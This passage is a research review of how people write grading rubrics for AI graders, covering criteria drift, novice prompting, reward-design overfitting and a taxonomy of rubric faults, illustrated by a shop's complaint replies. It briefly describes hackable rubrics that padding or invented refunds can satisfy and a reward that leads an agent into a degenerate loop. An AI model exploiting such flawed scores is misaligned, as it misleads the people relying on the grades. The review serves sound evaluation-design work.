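Deciding on criteria before looking at outputs would avoid these effects, but putting a preference into words can alter it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts (a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the other students).

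In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can lead people to focus on the wrong features and base their choices on them. Evaluating many attributes can make judgments more moderate, so the options seem more alike.

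A shop owner who has to explain in a rubric what makes a reply good may write "polite" and "short" because those qualities are easy to name. When applying the rubric, the owner may then start to prefer short, polite replies to helpful ones.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives reasons to be cautious about the jam study. Tastes are hard to describe, and the students may have matched their ratings to their stated reasons to seem consistent. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they had to rely on memory. Five early participants who gave their reasons right after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the timing matters, deployers should note what is wrong with an output while they are looking at it, as EvalGen lets them do.

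The jam study had experts to define a good answer, but the best available expert on the shop's replies is the owner, whose opinion is what changes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that when giving reasons changes someone's preference, the new preference might be better informed, but they argue that the change can also do harm. Whether criteria drift is an improvement or a harm can be disputed in the same way.

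### Learning or contamination

Drift may be a form of learning, which would bring later criteria closer to what the person wants. Many of the added criteria fit this explanation. An owner who objects as soon as they see an invented refund is like the business students who recognized an important objective as soon as they read it on a list. Shankar and colleagues compare the process to a court, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving. They doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, but their 40-minute sessions were too short to test this.

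Drift may also reflect bias from the outputs people happened to see. The rule about proper nouns moved toward what the model was already doing. The original rule may have been too strict, or the two participants may have become used to the model's mistakes and would have kept the rule if a better model had followed it. According to Shankar and colleagues, EvalGen alternated between showing outputs that looked likely to be bad and outputs that looked likely to be good, so the participants probably saw a different mix from the model's normal output.

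Their study cannot separate the two explanations, because it had no comparison group and did not test the criteria later. An experiment could give deployers the same task and randomly assign them to grade outputs from either a weak model or a strong one. Both groups would write criteria, revise them while grading, and then see each other's outputs and criteria. If drift is learning, each group should accept most of the other's additions and the rubrics should become more alike, whereas if it is contamination, the group that started with the weak model should keep a lower standard. Showing some outputs twice, as Zhang and colleagues did with one idea, would measure how much of the change is inconsistency.

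Two groups could still converge on the same mistake, such as rewarding length, so it would help if the deployers graded new outputs some weeks later without looking at either version of their rubric. If the drift reflects learning, the later version should match these new grades better, with higher coverage at the same false failure rate. The shop could also use evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's opinion, such as how many customers write again about the same problem.

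### When to freeze a rubric

If criteria drift mostly because the owner is learning, the owner should keep grading until new replies no longer prompt changes, then freeze the rubric and regrade the early replies by the final criteria. How many replies this takes depends on how common the faults are. In EvalGen, the user ends the grading by clicking a button labeled "I'm Tired", so a session can stop well before the criteria have settled.

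If drift is mostly contamination, the owner should write down what they want before reading any replies and keep that version for comparison. They should then read replies from more than one model in random order, and change a criterion only for a reason that doesn't depend on what the models tend to do.

Both processes probably occur, so it makes sense to treat adding a rule differently from relaxing a standard. When adding a rule, the owner can ask whether they would have agreed to it before seeing the reply that prompted it. A ban on promising money the shop does not owe would easily pass this test. Relaxing a standard needs a better justification, because if the model often fails to meet it, that may be a reason to improve the model and keep the standard.

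Regardless of when the criteria are frozen, they have to stay fixed while anyone compares scores, because an 8 under the old rubric doesn't mean the same thing as an 8 under the new one. In their checklist, Chehbouni and colleagues ask people who build graders whether they changed the criteria after tuning the grader, and what made them stop.

A frozen rubric is also tied to the kind of outputs its author graded. Shankar and colleagues warn that a new model or an edited prompt can make criteria drift again, and that users may have to regrade outputs or rethink their criteria. Optimization is meant to change the outputs, so the rubric's owner should read a fresh sample after each round of training and be ready to revise the rubric.

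## How novices write and test instructions

Few researchers have watched lay people write a first rubric for an AI grader and decide whether it works. More have watched them write prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to produce. Prompts and rubrics are both short pieces of plain text written for a model, but their authors get different feedback, so findings about prompts apply only partly to rubrics.

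### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, observed ten people without AI expertise as they tried to improve a chatbot that guides a home cook through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers' no-code tool, BotDesigner, let participants edit the prompt, chat with the bot, mark its mistakes, and try a new prompt on the same conversations.

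The participants avoided this kind of systematic testing and worked opportunistically. They chatted until the bot did something they disliked, changed the prompt to fix that, and chatted again. Because they did not go back to earlier conversations, they could not tell whether a change had broken something that used to work.

Participants also drew conclusions from single cases. One good reply could convince them that a problem was solved, and one bad reply could convince them that the model couldn't do what they asked. GPT-3's replies varied even when the prompt stayed the same, so a single reply was weak evidence either way. A fix that works in half of all conversations has a 50% chance of looking perfect when tested in one conversation, but only about a 3% chance when tested in five.

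Many of the novices' expectations came from their experience instructing people. They preferred telling the bot what to do over showing it examples, and they tended to be polite and to avoid repeating themselves. A person might find repetition rude and would rarely need a sample conversation to understand a simple request, but examples and repetition often helped with GPT-3.

The study had no comparison group of experts, so it cannot show that these habits are peculiar to novices.

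### Habits that persist and habits that matter less

Professional developers also start with a few cases. One developer interviewed for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) ran a prompt by hand on three or four examples, then on 50 to 100 once a proper evaluation was in place. In *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), several people who had built software on language models said they tried out prompts and looked over the results, while others wrote test cases in advance. Experience may have more effect on whether people go on to a larger test than on how they begin.

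Novices struggle to write instructions even when the testing is done for them. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), 120 students who had completed one programming course saw sample inputs and outputs for eight small programs and had to describe the programs in words. The model Codex wrote code from their descriptions, and the study's website checked whether it worked. The average student eventually solved 57% of the problems, but only 24% of attempts succeeded. One student needed 32 attempts to solve a problem. Some students were baffled when the same prompt produced different code, and one asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?"

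Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, examined 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in the same experiment and found that the failing ones usually lacked information. Many students, however, felt that the model had failed to understand a good description. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the facts a prompt should convey, such as that a program totaling a grocery bill had to round the result to two decimal places. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every fact on the list and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

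The teachers drew up the lists partly by looking at successful prompts, so some of this difference is built in. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers replaced technical terms in the prompts with other terms that students use, some more standard and some less, and ran the prompts again. Some of the less standard terms made the results worse, but correcting a student's vocabulary did not reliably fix a failing prompt.

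Students who got stuck mostly kept rewording their prompts. Those whose edits led back to a wrong result they had already seen went on to solve the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students whose edits never did. Three-quarters of the edits made in these loops only rephrased the prompt, although the prompts nearly always lacked a necessary fact.

Codex is an old model, and current ones would probably fill in more of the missing facts. But *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) cites earlier studies in listing vague and underspecified prompts among the common barriers. The paper's 45-minute lesson did not raise students' scores by a statistically significant amount.

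Habits that clashed with GPT-3's quirks probably matter less now. Repetition and sample conversations are less necessary with a model that follows plain instructions well. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) notes that stronger models may gain less from complex prompting and that earlier findings may not fully transfer. The conclusion that these habits matter less is an inference from improvements in models, since none of these studies repeated the cooking task with a current one.

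Small tests remain a problem, and they can be more misleading with better models because failures are rarer. If a model fails in 2% of conversations, someone who tests five conversations will see no failures about 90% of the time.

### What users have to imagine first

People may leave out a necessary fact because they have not yet worked out what they want. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, developed a theory of this from cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, without an experiment. In ordinary software, buttons and menus show what is possible. A blank text box does not, so users have to form a detailed intention on their own. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that gets a good result. It consists of three gaps:

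- In the capability gap, users do not know what exactly the task should be. Someone who asks a model to cut a two-page text to one page may not have decided which details to keep.
- In the instruction gap, they do not know how to tell the model what they want.
- In the intentionality gap, they do not know what output to expect. Someone who types only "Write a toast for Taylor" has no picture of a good toast to compare the result with, so they can't easily judge whether the model could do better.

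Users who start with a vague idea may also fixate on the first output and make small improvements to it when a quite different one would serve them better. This is one way the outputs people happen to see could distort their criteria.

The instruction gap has probably narrowed. Subramonyam and colleagues thought that slight rewording could greatly change a model's output, but Lucchetti and colleagues found mostly weak effects when they swapped technical terms. Better models do less to close the other two gaps, which concern the user's own plans. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge.

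People who write criteria face the intentionality gap at the start, because a criterion states what they expect. Someone who prompts for a toast can find out afterwards what they expected of it. The shop owner cannot write "offers a next step" without some picture of a good reply. That may make criteria harder to write than a quick prompt, but it also makes the owner do some of the imagining that the prompt would let them skip.

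### Eight practitioners writing for a grader

Even people who evaluate models for a living find it hard to write criteria for a grader. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight data scientists, engineers and managers at a large technology company as the participants wrote criteria. The participants, whom the researchers call domain experts, specialized in model evaluation, so they knew far more about graders than most deployers do.

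All eight participants were asked to find the best model for writing news headlines. They typed their criteria into an empty text box in a tool called EvaluLLM. An AI grader compared the models' headlines in pairs, and the tool showed how often each model won. Participants could also pick the best headlines themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and see how often the grader agreed with them.

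One participant struggled because the tool required criteria before showing any headlines. Another said it was hard to express criteria in a way that made sense to the model, and to work out "in your own mind" what makes a title good. These difficulties correspond to the instruction and intentionality gaps.

Participants tended to begin with accuracy and turn to style later, so a first draft may lack the more subjective criteria. Some spelled out a step-by-step grading procedure when the tool needed only the criteria. Participants wanted editable templates and several rounds of revision, and one asked the tool to "Tell me when to quit." They also wanted results for each criterion, because a win rate did not show which criteria a model had won on.

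Another participant said that clients often don't know what they want. A deployer who hires a specialist to write the rubric would therefore still have to work out what they want.

The interviews show what eight people found difficult when using one tool, but not how good the finished criteria were, because Pan and colleagues had no independent standard for a good headline.

### Fitting a reward to one learner

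*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) did have such a standard, because it gave participants a small computer game with a known goal. An agent moved around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty.

The 30 participants had training in reinforcement learning. Each wrote a reward function, which plays the same role as a rubric's score. Here it consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. During a one-hour session, they could train agents, look at the results and change anything. On average, they each tried about four reward functions.

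When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions favored the right behavior, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only an easy layout could miss a fault that appeared in a harder one.

One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was better than being hungry and thirsty, and gave the better state a reward of 0.3. With that participant's rewards, the agent's best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) set rewards by how good each state seemed, and only 30% remarked on how the rewards would add up over time. The shop owner made a similar mistake by giving three points for naming a refund, even though naming one is good only when the shop owes it.

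Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted, that is, chosen a reward function that worked well with one learning algorithm but badly with others. The researchers trained three standard learning algorithms on the reward functions that participants had tried. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and chosen one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had tried but not chosen another that did much better with at least one algorithm. In one case, an earlier reward function led to a total of 138,092 steps without hunger during training, while the final one led to 1,031.

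The test is easy to fail, since one better result with any of three algorithms counts as overfitting. Participants also had a reason to tailor their reward functions to their own learner, because the researchers offered a bonus for the best combinations of the two. The paper's computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed, then changed one setting of the learner and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

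Trial and error is also the normal way to design rewards. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used it for their most recent reward function.

A deployer who adjusts a rubric until it ranks one model's outputs correctly may overfit in the same way. If the shop's current model never invents refunds, a rubric that fails to penalize them will still rank its replies sensibly, and the owner will see no reason to change it. The fault will appear only after the owner switches models or starts training on the score. This is untested, because nobody in the study wrote criteria in words.

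### What a score hides

A prompt writer gets back an output to read, while a criteria writer gets back a score and sees the outputs only by choosing to read them. Suppose the shop's rubric scores 100 replies, ten of them to customers who are owed nothing. The model invents a refund in five of those ten and honestly refuses in the other five. The rubric gives each honest refusal 5/8 and every other reply full marks, so the average score is about 98%. If the model gets worse and invents a refund in all ten cases, the average rises to 100%. An owner who watched only the score would think the model had improved, but one who read those ten replies might notice the fault.

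Writers also don't see when the grader misreads their criteria, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that this happens often. With an ordinary prompt, they can at least see how the model interpreted it.

A low score can also come from the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program given only the rubric text, without the answer, predicted graders' verdicts better than chance. The graders may still have been right, since some requirements are harder to meet and even a perfect grader would fail them more often. But a criterion's author who sees only the score cannot tell whether the output was poor or the criterion was unclear or unusually demanding.

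Seeing the output helps only people who can judge it. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* that 32 beginning programmers had trouble understanding model-written code. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) reports signs that students who struggle with programming overestimate how often such code is correct. The shop owner knows complaints better than a beginner knows code, but could still miss a refund that the model made up.

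Scores make some errors easier to notice. Reading three replies tells the owner little about the next hundred, but a grader can score them all. If the results are broken down by criterion, as the EvaluLLM participants wanted, a criterion that every output passes or every output fails is easy to spot. That criterion may be badly worded or add nothing to the comparison.

### Which habits should carry over to criteria

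Habits that come from what people know and imagine should carry over more reliably than habits that depend on reading an output after each edit.

| Habit when writing prompts | Does it carry over to criteria? |
|---|---|
| Testing on a few convenient cases | Probably. Professionals do it too, and reading outputs to check a grader is slow. |
| Leaving out necessary facts | Probably. The author has to think of them in both cases. |
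| Expecting the model to understand as a person would | Probably. A score gives the author little reason to doubt it. |
| Drawing conclusions from one success or failure | Untested. An average over many outputs could prevent this, but one high average could also end the testing too early. |
| Rewording when a fact is missing | Untested. The students reworded after the website told them they had failed, and a faulty rubric may give no such signal. |
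| Preferring instructions to examples | Untested in lay people. Some EvaluLLM participants asked for examples. |
| Politeness and reluctance to repeat | Untested, but unlikely to matter much with current graders. |

In the closest experiment with lay people, 37 non-programmers built personal content filters, partly by writing prompts. Like grading criteria, these prompts classify text that already exists.

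## Vague wording, stand-in measures and wrong weights in finished rubrics

Some faults in a rubric are visible before a grader uses it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts these faults into nine failure modes, which make up its Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT).

RIFT is based on experts' criticisms of 85 existing rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. For the first batch, three experts wrote down whatever they thought was wrong with each rubric, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on their comments. The experts corrected these categories, used them to label the next batch, and changed them again when a fault did not fit. They stopped after four rounds and 255 annotations, three per rubric, when they agreed that further rubrics no longer led to new categories.

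Applied to the shop's replies to complaints, the nine modes look like this:

| Failure mode | Faulty | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language: nothing shows what an evaluative word means | "The reply is professional" | "The reply is professional, meaning that it contains no insults, slang or sarcasm" |
| Ungrounded verification: a fact with nothing to check it against | "The refund amount is correct" | "The refund amount matches the attached order record" |
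| Non-atomic: several requirements in one item | "The reply apologizes, explains the cause and offers a next step" (6 points) | Three criteria worth 2 points each |
| Missing criteria: nothing covers a requirement of the task | No criterion about refunds the shop does not owe | "The reply promises no refund that the attached terms rule out" |
| Rigid: stricter than the task requires | "The reply opens with 'We sincerely apologize'" | "The reply apologizes" |
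| Redundant criteria: two items reward the same thing | "The reply apologizes" and "The reply says sorry" | One of the two |
| Hackable: padding earns full marks | "The reply lists at least five solutions" | "The reply offers a solution that fits the customer's problem" |
| Misaligned: the wrong goal | "The reply recommends another product" | "The reply addresses the customer's complaint" |
| Miscalibrated weighting: minor items outweigh major ones | Apology 5 points, correct refund information 1 point | Apology 1 point, correct refund information 5 points |

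The modes overlap. The shop owner's original rubric was hackable because it gave full marks to an invented refund, and it was also missing a criterion against such refunds. But RIFT's "missing criteria" covers less than omission does, because someone checking for it looks for requirements that the task's prompt implies. If the owner never wrote the refund terms down anywhere, the checker can't notice that the rubric lacks them.

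### Words that leave the standard open

Under RIFT, a rubric can use a word like "professional" if it also gives an example, a threshold or a rule that shows what the word means. Otherwise, the grader has to decide what counts as professional.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a grader has to return a verdict, so it must choose one interpretation of a vague term. A new employee who doesn't know what the owner means by "professional" can ask instead. The paper's example is an OpenAI rubric that uses terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints" to detect political bias in ChatGPT's answers. Different political traditions understand these terms differently. A grader that always chooses the same interpretation will give consistent verdicts, even if the author meant a different one.

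Experts using the same rubric can also read it differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer from the Thai bar exam that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. All three agreed that the candidate had reached the right result. The candidate had discussed the relevant section of the law without giving its number, and the examiners apparently disagreed about how much that mattered.

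Ferrari and Gnesi note in *Ambiguity cues in requirements elicitation interviews* (2016) that the dangerous misunderstandings in requirements interviews are the ones the analyst doesn't notice. In *Interview review* (2018), they found that going back over the interviews can reveal many ambiguities that nobody detected at the time. A rubric is easier to go back over than a conversation. The shop owner could ask an employee to apply each criterion to a real reply and explain the verdict.

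Many rubrics use several levels of quality instead of pass or fail. Brookhart (2018), in *Appropriate Criteria*, reserves the word "rubric" for tools that have both criteria and descriptions of performance levels. By that definition, the shop owner has written a checklist. Level descriptions can make a standard clearer, but they also add words that may be vague.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI graders with trained human raters on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Each essay received a level from 1 to 5 on each of six traits. The grammar levels differed only in how many errors they allowed, from errors "throughout" to "many", "some", "minimal", and "few or no" errors. The cohesion levels described things a reader can point to, such as transitional words and a logical order of ideas.

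| Trait | Four AI graders matched the human label | One human rater matched the other |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.4–19.0% | 50.4% |
| Cohesion | 35.8–44.6% | 45.3% |

On grammar, the AI graders placed essays one to two levels too low on average. They were better at ranking essays than at choosing levels. When the researchers raised every score on all six traits by one level, the graders agreed with the human labels about as often as the human raters agreed with each other. The graders apparently put the line between "many errors" and "some errors" in the wrong place. The human raters had probably learned where that line falls during their training, which used the standard of other English learners.

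The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody rewrote the grammar levels to see whether the graders improved. Grammar and cohesion also differ in other ways. The rubric described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have made the graders stricter. With the same rubric text, another model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human label on grammar for 40.7% of essays.

What raters mean by a word can also depend on what they are used to seeing. Rao and Callison-Burch had AI graders use the same criterion to score how interesting a chatbot's replies were in two collections of dialogues. The graders scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human raters on one collection and at most 0.31 below them on the other. The researchers think the raters judged each reply against the others in its collection, a standard the criterion did not mention.

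If the shop owner wants levels for apologies, "somewhat apologetic" and "very apologetic" would have the same weakness as the grammar scale. A better version would give one point to a reply that only says sorry and two to one that also names what went wrong for this customer.

### Criteria that graders apply unreliably

Even a clear criterion is useless if the grader lacks the facts to check it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) therefore tells the experts writing its rubrics to use criteria that a grader can assess from the rubric and the response alone. People easily break this rule when they know the facts. The shop owner knows the refund terms by heart, so "the refund is correct" seems complete, but the grader cannot look up the refund.

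Some criteria cause problems even when the grader has everything it needs. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 as graders. They gave each grader the same instructions with small changes, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between outputs. This estimate, called reliability, runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 is the usual minimum.

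The seven graders reached reliabilities of 0.83 to 0.93 when rating the relevance of news summaries, but only 0.34 to 0.53 when judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, which gives less information than a rating. That may not fully explain the gap, because reliabilities were 0.70 to 0.73 on another yes-or-no question, which asked whether the reply used a given fact.

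Rao and Callison-Burch used replies from the same collection, and their results suggest that people and AI graders may apply "understandable" differently. In their criterion, they told the graders to ignore whether a reply was otherwise well-formed. The human raters, who had the collection's original instructions, failed replies that contradicted themselves. Each grader failed at most about a third of the 23 replies that the raters had failed.

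Longer instructions do not always solve this. When Choi and colleagues gave the graders more detailed instructions, small changes in wording generally affected the scores less, but reliability barely rose. Switching from a three-point scale to a five-point one raised reliability more, to between 0.90 and 0.95 on the three criteria they tested. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

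Another option is to let a model rewrite the criteria that graders disagree about. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this with five graders. They broke each rubric into parts, found the parts on which the graders' verdicts differed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the same number of edits to other parts of the rubric hardly raised it. But the graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards they had set in advance.

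The rewriting model was given the outputs and the graders' explanations but no human judgments, so it could give a vague phrase a clear meaning that people hadn't intended. An owner who asks a model to clarify "professional" still has to read the new definition and decide whether it is right.

### Several requirements in one criterion

A compound criterion, which RIFT calls non-atomic, bundles several requirements into one item. Suppose a reply to a complaint apologizes and offers a next step but doesn't explain the cause. If a single six-point criterion requires all three, a strict grader gives the reply nothing. A lenient grader might give it all six points, an error that does more damage when the score is used to train a model. With three separate criteria worth two points each, the reply gets four.

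Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much scores change when a single criterion bundles several items. They used HealthBench Professional, a collection of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria ask for "all of the following" and others for "at least one of the following". The researchers split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader score the same answers again.

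Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by an average of 18.9 points out of 100 in the affected conversations, because answers now received credit for meeting some of the requirements. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points in the affected conversations, because an answer that met one option got full marks under the original wording but only a share of them after the split. In 52 of 219 such cases, the answer had met exactly one option.

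The effect is reversed for criteria that subtract points. On another collection, MentalHealthBench, just over half of the "at least one of" bundles were penalties, and splitting all the bundles slightly raised most models' scores. The models' rankings did not change on either collection. Bundling is therefore a bigger problem for someone who needs to know whether an output is good enough than for someone who only wants to pick the best of several clearly different models.

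Splitting a criterion does not always improve it. Dixit and Hosseini note that a physician may have meant "at least one of". In the shop, "offers a repair, a replacement or a refund" is a sensible criterion if any one of them would satisfy the customer. Three separate criteria would give the highest score to a reply that offers all three. Requirements should have separate points if the owner would be happier with a reply that meets two of them than with one that meets only one.

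Compound criteria can also make a rubric look better than it is. When Aich and colleagues deliberately merged criteria, the average criterion seemed more relevant to the task because each one covered more of it. A deployer who asks a model to rate each criterion's relevance could therefore get a higher rating for a worse rubric.

### Easy measures in place of quality

A stand-in measure rewards something easy to check that often accompanies good work. In one of RIFT's examples, a rubric for a recommendation gives five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for listing at least ten disadvantages. It doesn't require them to be relevant or even different from each other. A better example, for a list of study tips, gives a point for each tip that doesn't repeat another and includes a concrete example of how to apply it.

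Even sensible criteria can have a similar effect when the easy ones provide many of the points. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyzes a study in which three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six, and four older language models wrote the other 24. The undergraduates had helped develop the rubric, which had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

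| Criterion | Maximum | Student essays | AI essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Appropriate register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| All 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

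Spelling and register (for example, avoiding colloquial expressions) made up 8.19 points (44.7%) of the 18.35-point difference. The rubric gave ten points for spelling to any essay with errors in fewer than 1% of its words, and every AI essay received them. It gave either ten points or none for creative content, without defining "creative". The three readers agreed only weakly about creativity and natural phrasing, so the student essays' lead on these criteria is uncertain.

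Correct spelling is part of good writing, and the AI essays would still lead by about ten points without these two criteria. They also scored higher on evidence and organization. The study shows that a total can depend heavily on qualities few people would name first when asked what makes an argument good, but it doesn't show that the students wrote better essays. It included only six student essays, so the exact share could easily differ in another sample. The readers had also seen which earlier essays came from AI before they helped write the rubric.

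Every AI essay got full marks for spelling, so that criterion didn't help compare them. In the shop, almost every reply would probably also pass "the reply has no spelling mistakes". The owner could drop that criterion and give its points to "the reply names the specific problem the customer reported".

### Weights that run against importance

A rubric's weights can favor the wrong outputs even if every criterion is sound. Aich and colleagues looked for this problem in 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work such as reports and half for technical computer tasks.

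To judge importance, they borrowed a measure from personnel psychology called the content validity ratio. Members of a panel say whether each criterion is essential to the task. If *n* of *N* members say yes, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

which is 1 if all of them consider the criterion essential and −1 if none do. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these ratios and the sizes of the weights. A correlation of 1 means that the weights put the criteria in the same order of importance as the panel does, and a negative correlation means that the weights tend to run the other way.

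The correlation averaged +0.195 across 48 rubrics and was negative in 10 of them. It could not be calculated for the other 12 rubrics because the panel had given every criterion the same ratio, so there was no order to compare.

The panel consisted of five personas that GPT-5.5 generated for each task, such as a cardiologist and the medical director of an ambulance service. The finding is therefore that experts' weights agreed only loosely with a language model's opinion of what was essential, and the experts may have been right in some cases where they disagreed with the model. Five personas simulated by one model are also likely to share its mistakes, so their votes are weaker evidence than those of five independent people. Five yes-or-no votes allow only six possible ratios per criterion, which makes the result for any single rubric imprecise, and some of the ten negative correlations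 could be due to chance.

A second measure is easier for a deployer to use. For each rubric, the researchers calculated how much of the score an output would keep if it failed only the essential criterion with the smallest weight. The average was 95%. This is hard to avoid in long rubrics, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5% of the score.

The shop owner can do the same calculation by hand. Suppose the new rubric gives 2 points for an apology, 3 for a next step and 1 for promising only refunds that the terms allow. A reply that meets the first two criteria but promises a refund the terms don't allow gets 5 of 6 points, or 83%. A reply that meets the last two but omits the apology gets 4 of 6, or 67%. If the owner raises the weight of the refund criterion from 1 to 5, the first reply gets 50% and the second gets 80%.

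If an invented refund is never acceptable, the owner may prefer a rule that scores any reply containing one as zero. Aich and colleagues did not study such rules.

Redundant criteria also change the weights. An owner who gives 2 points for an apology and another 2 for saying sorry has unintentionally made the apology worth 4. Minor criteria also add some noise to the grading. In *Autorubric* (2026), two graders checked 931 criteria on the outputs of three research systems. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.48 for criteria with the lowest weight, which the paper describes as nice to have, and 0.57 and 0.53 for the two higher weights. The difference is small, but an author with many minor criteria could make grading a little more consistent by removing some.

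### How common the faults are

Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version of RIFT to look for faults in medical rubrics. That version had eight modes. It put misaligned and rigid criteria in one category and had no category for wrong weights. Language models did all the labeling.

| Fault | HealthBench Professional, according to GPT-5.4 | HealthBench Professional, according to most of five models | MentalHealthBench, according to GLM-5.3 Flash |
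|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% | 43.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Missing criteria (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% | 64.0% |

The other faults concern whole rubrics. For two of them, the estimates for HealthBench Professional depended almost entirely on which model did the labeling. Models labeled between 1.6% and 41.9% of its rubrics as hackable, and between 12.4% and 89.7% as unlikely to separate good answers from bad ones. GLM-5.3 Flash found redundant criteria in 8.8% of MentalHealthBench conversations. On LiveMedBench, three models labeled 3.8% to 15.9% of criteria as non-atomic, while a separate check suggested the true share was 7% to 19%.

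The models that disagreed about faults agreed more closely when they graded answers, so applying a criterion is evidently easier for them than judging whether it is a good one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models reached 0.74 to 0.88 on whether an answer met a criterion. They averaged only 0.08 to 0.30 on whether a criterion was faulty, depending on the fault.

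Aich and colleagues found something similar when they deliberately damaged expert-written rubrics. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say that there was none, and it was right 56.7% of the time. It called only 18% of the unaltered rubrics healthy, though some of these may have had real faults, which would make this result less bad than it looks. It identified the fault in none of the 60 rubrics from which the researchers had removed the information needed to check facts. A statistical classifier based on 17 measurements of each rubric identified the fault in 75.0% of damaged rubrics, but it relied on comparing each one with its undamaged original, which a deployer would not have.

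The highest rates in the medical audit also need some interpretation. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per conversation, which helps explain why most of its rubrics leave out something the conversation calls for. If a physician requires a warning the user never requested, a model that compares the criterion with the user's message could label it rigid. It could also label the shop owner's rule against invented refunds rigid, since no customer asks for it.

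### Whether lay authors do worse

Most of the people who wrote these rubrics were experts in their subject, and none of the studies compared them with lay authors on the same task. We can therefore only infer what the faults in these rubrics imply for a shop owner.

Subject experts also seem to make mistakes in how they word and structure criteria. Physicians wrote the bundled medical criteria, and language models found vague words in many of them. Teachers have had similar trouble for decades. In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), James Popham complained that flaws made many rubrics "almost worthless". According to a catalogue entry from the Education Reform Network, he meant both teacher-made and commercial rubrics. Writing a criterion that two readers will apply in the same way is a separate skill, which people don't learn from practising medicine or running a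 shop. Lay authors probably bundle requirements and use vague words at least as often as experts do.

Non-experts may do worse when fixing a vague criterion takes knowledge of the subject. A writer has to know which facts a good answer contains to replace "medically accurate" with something checkable. A writer who doesn't know them may use stand-ins such as length, a confident tone or the number of sources.

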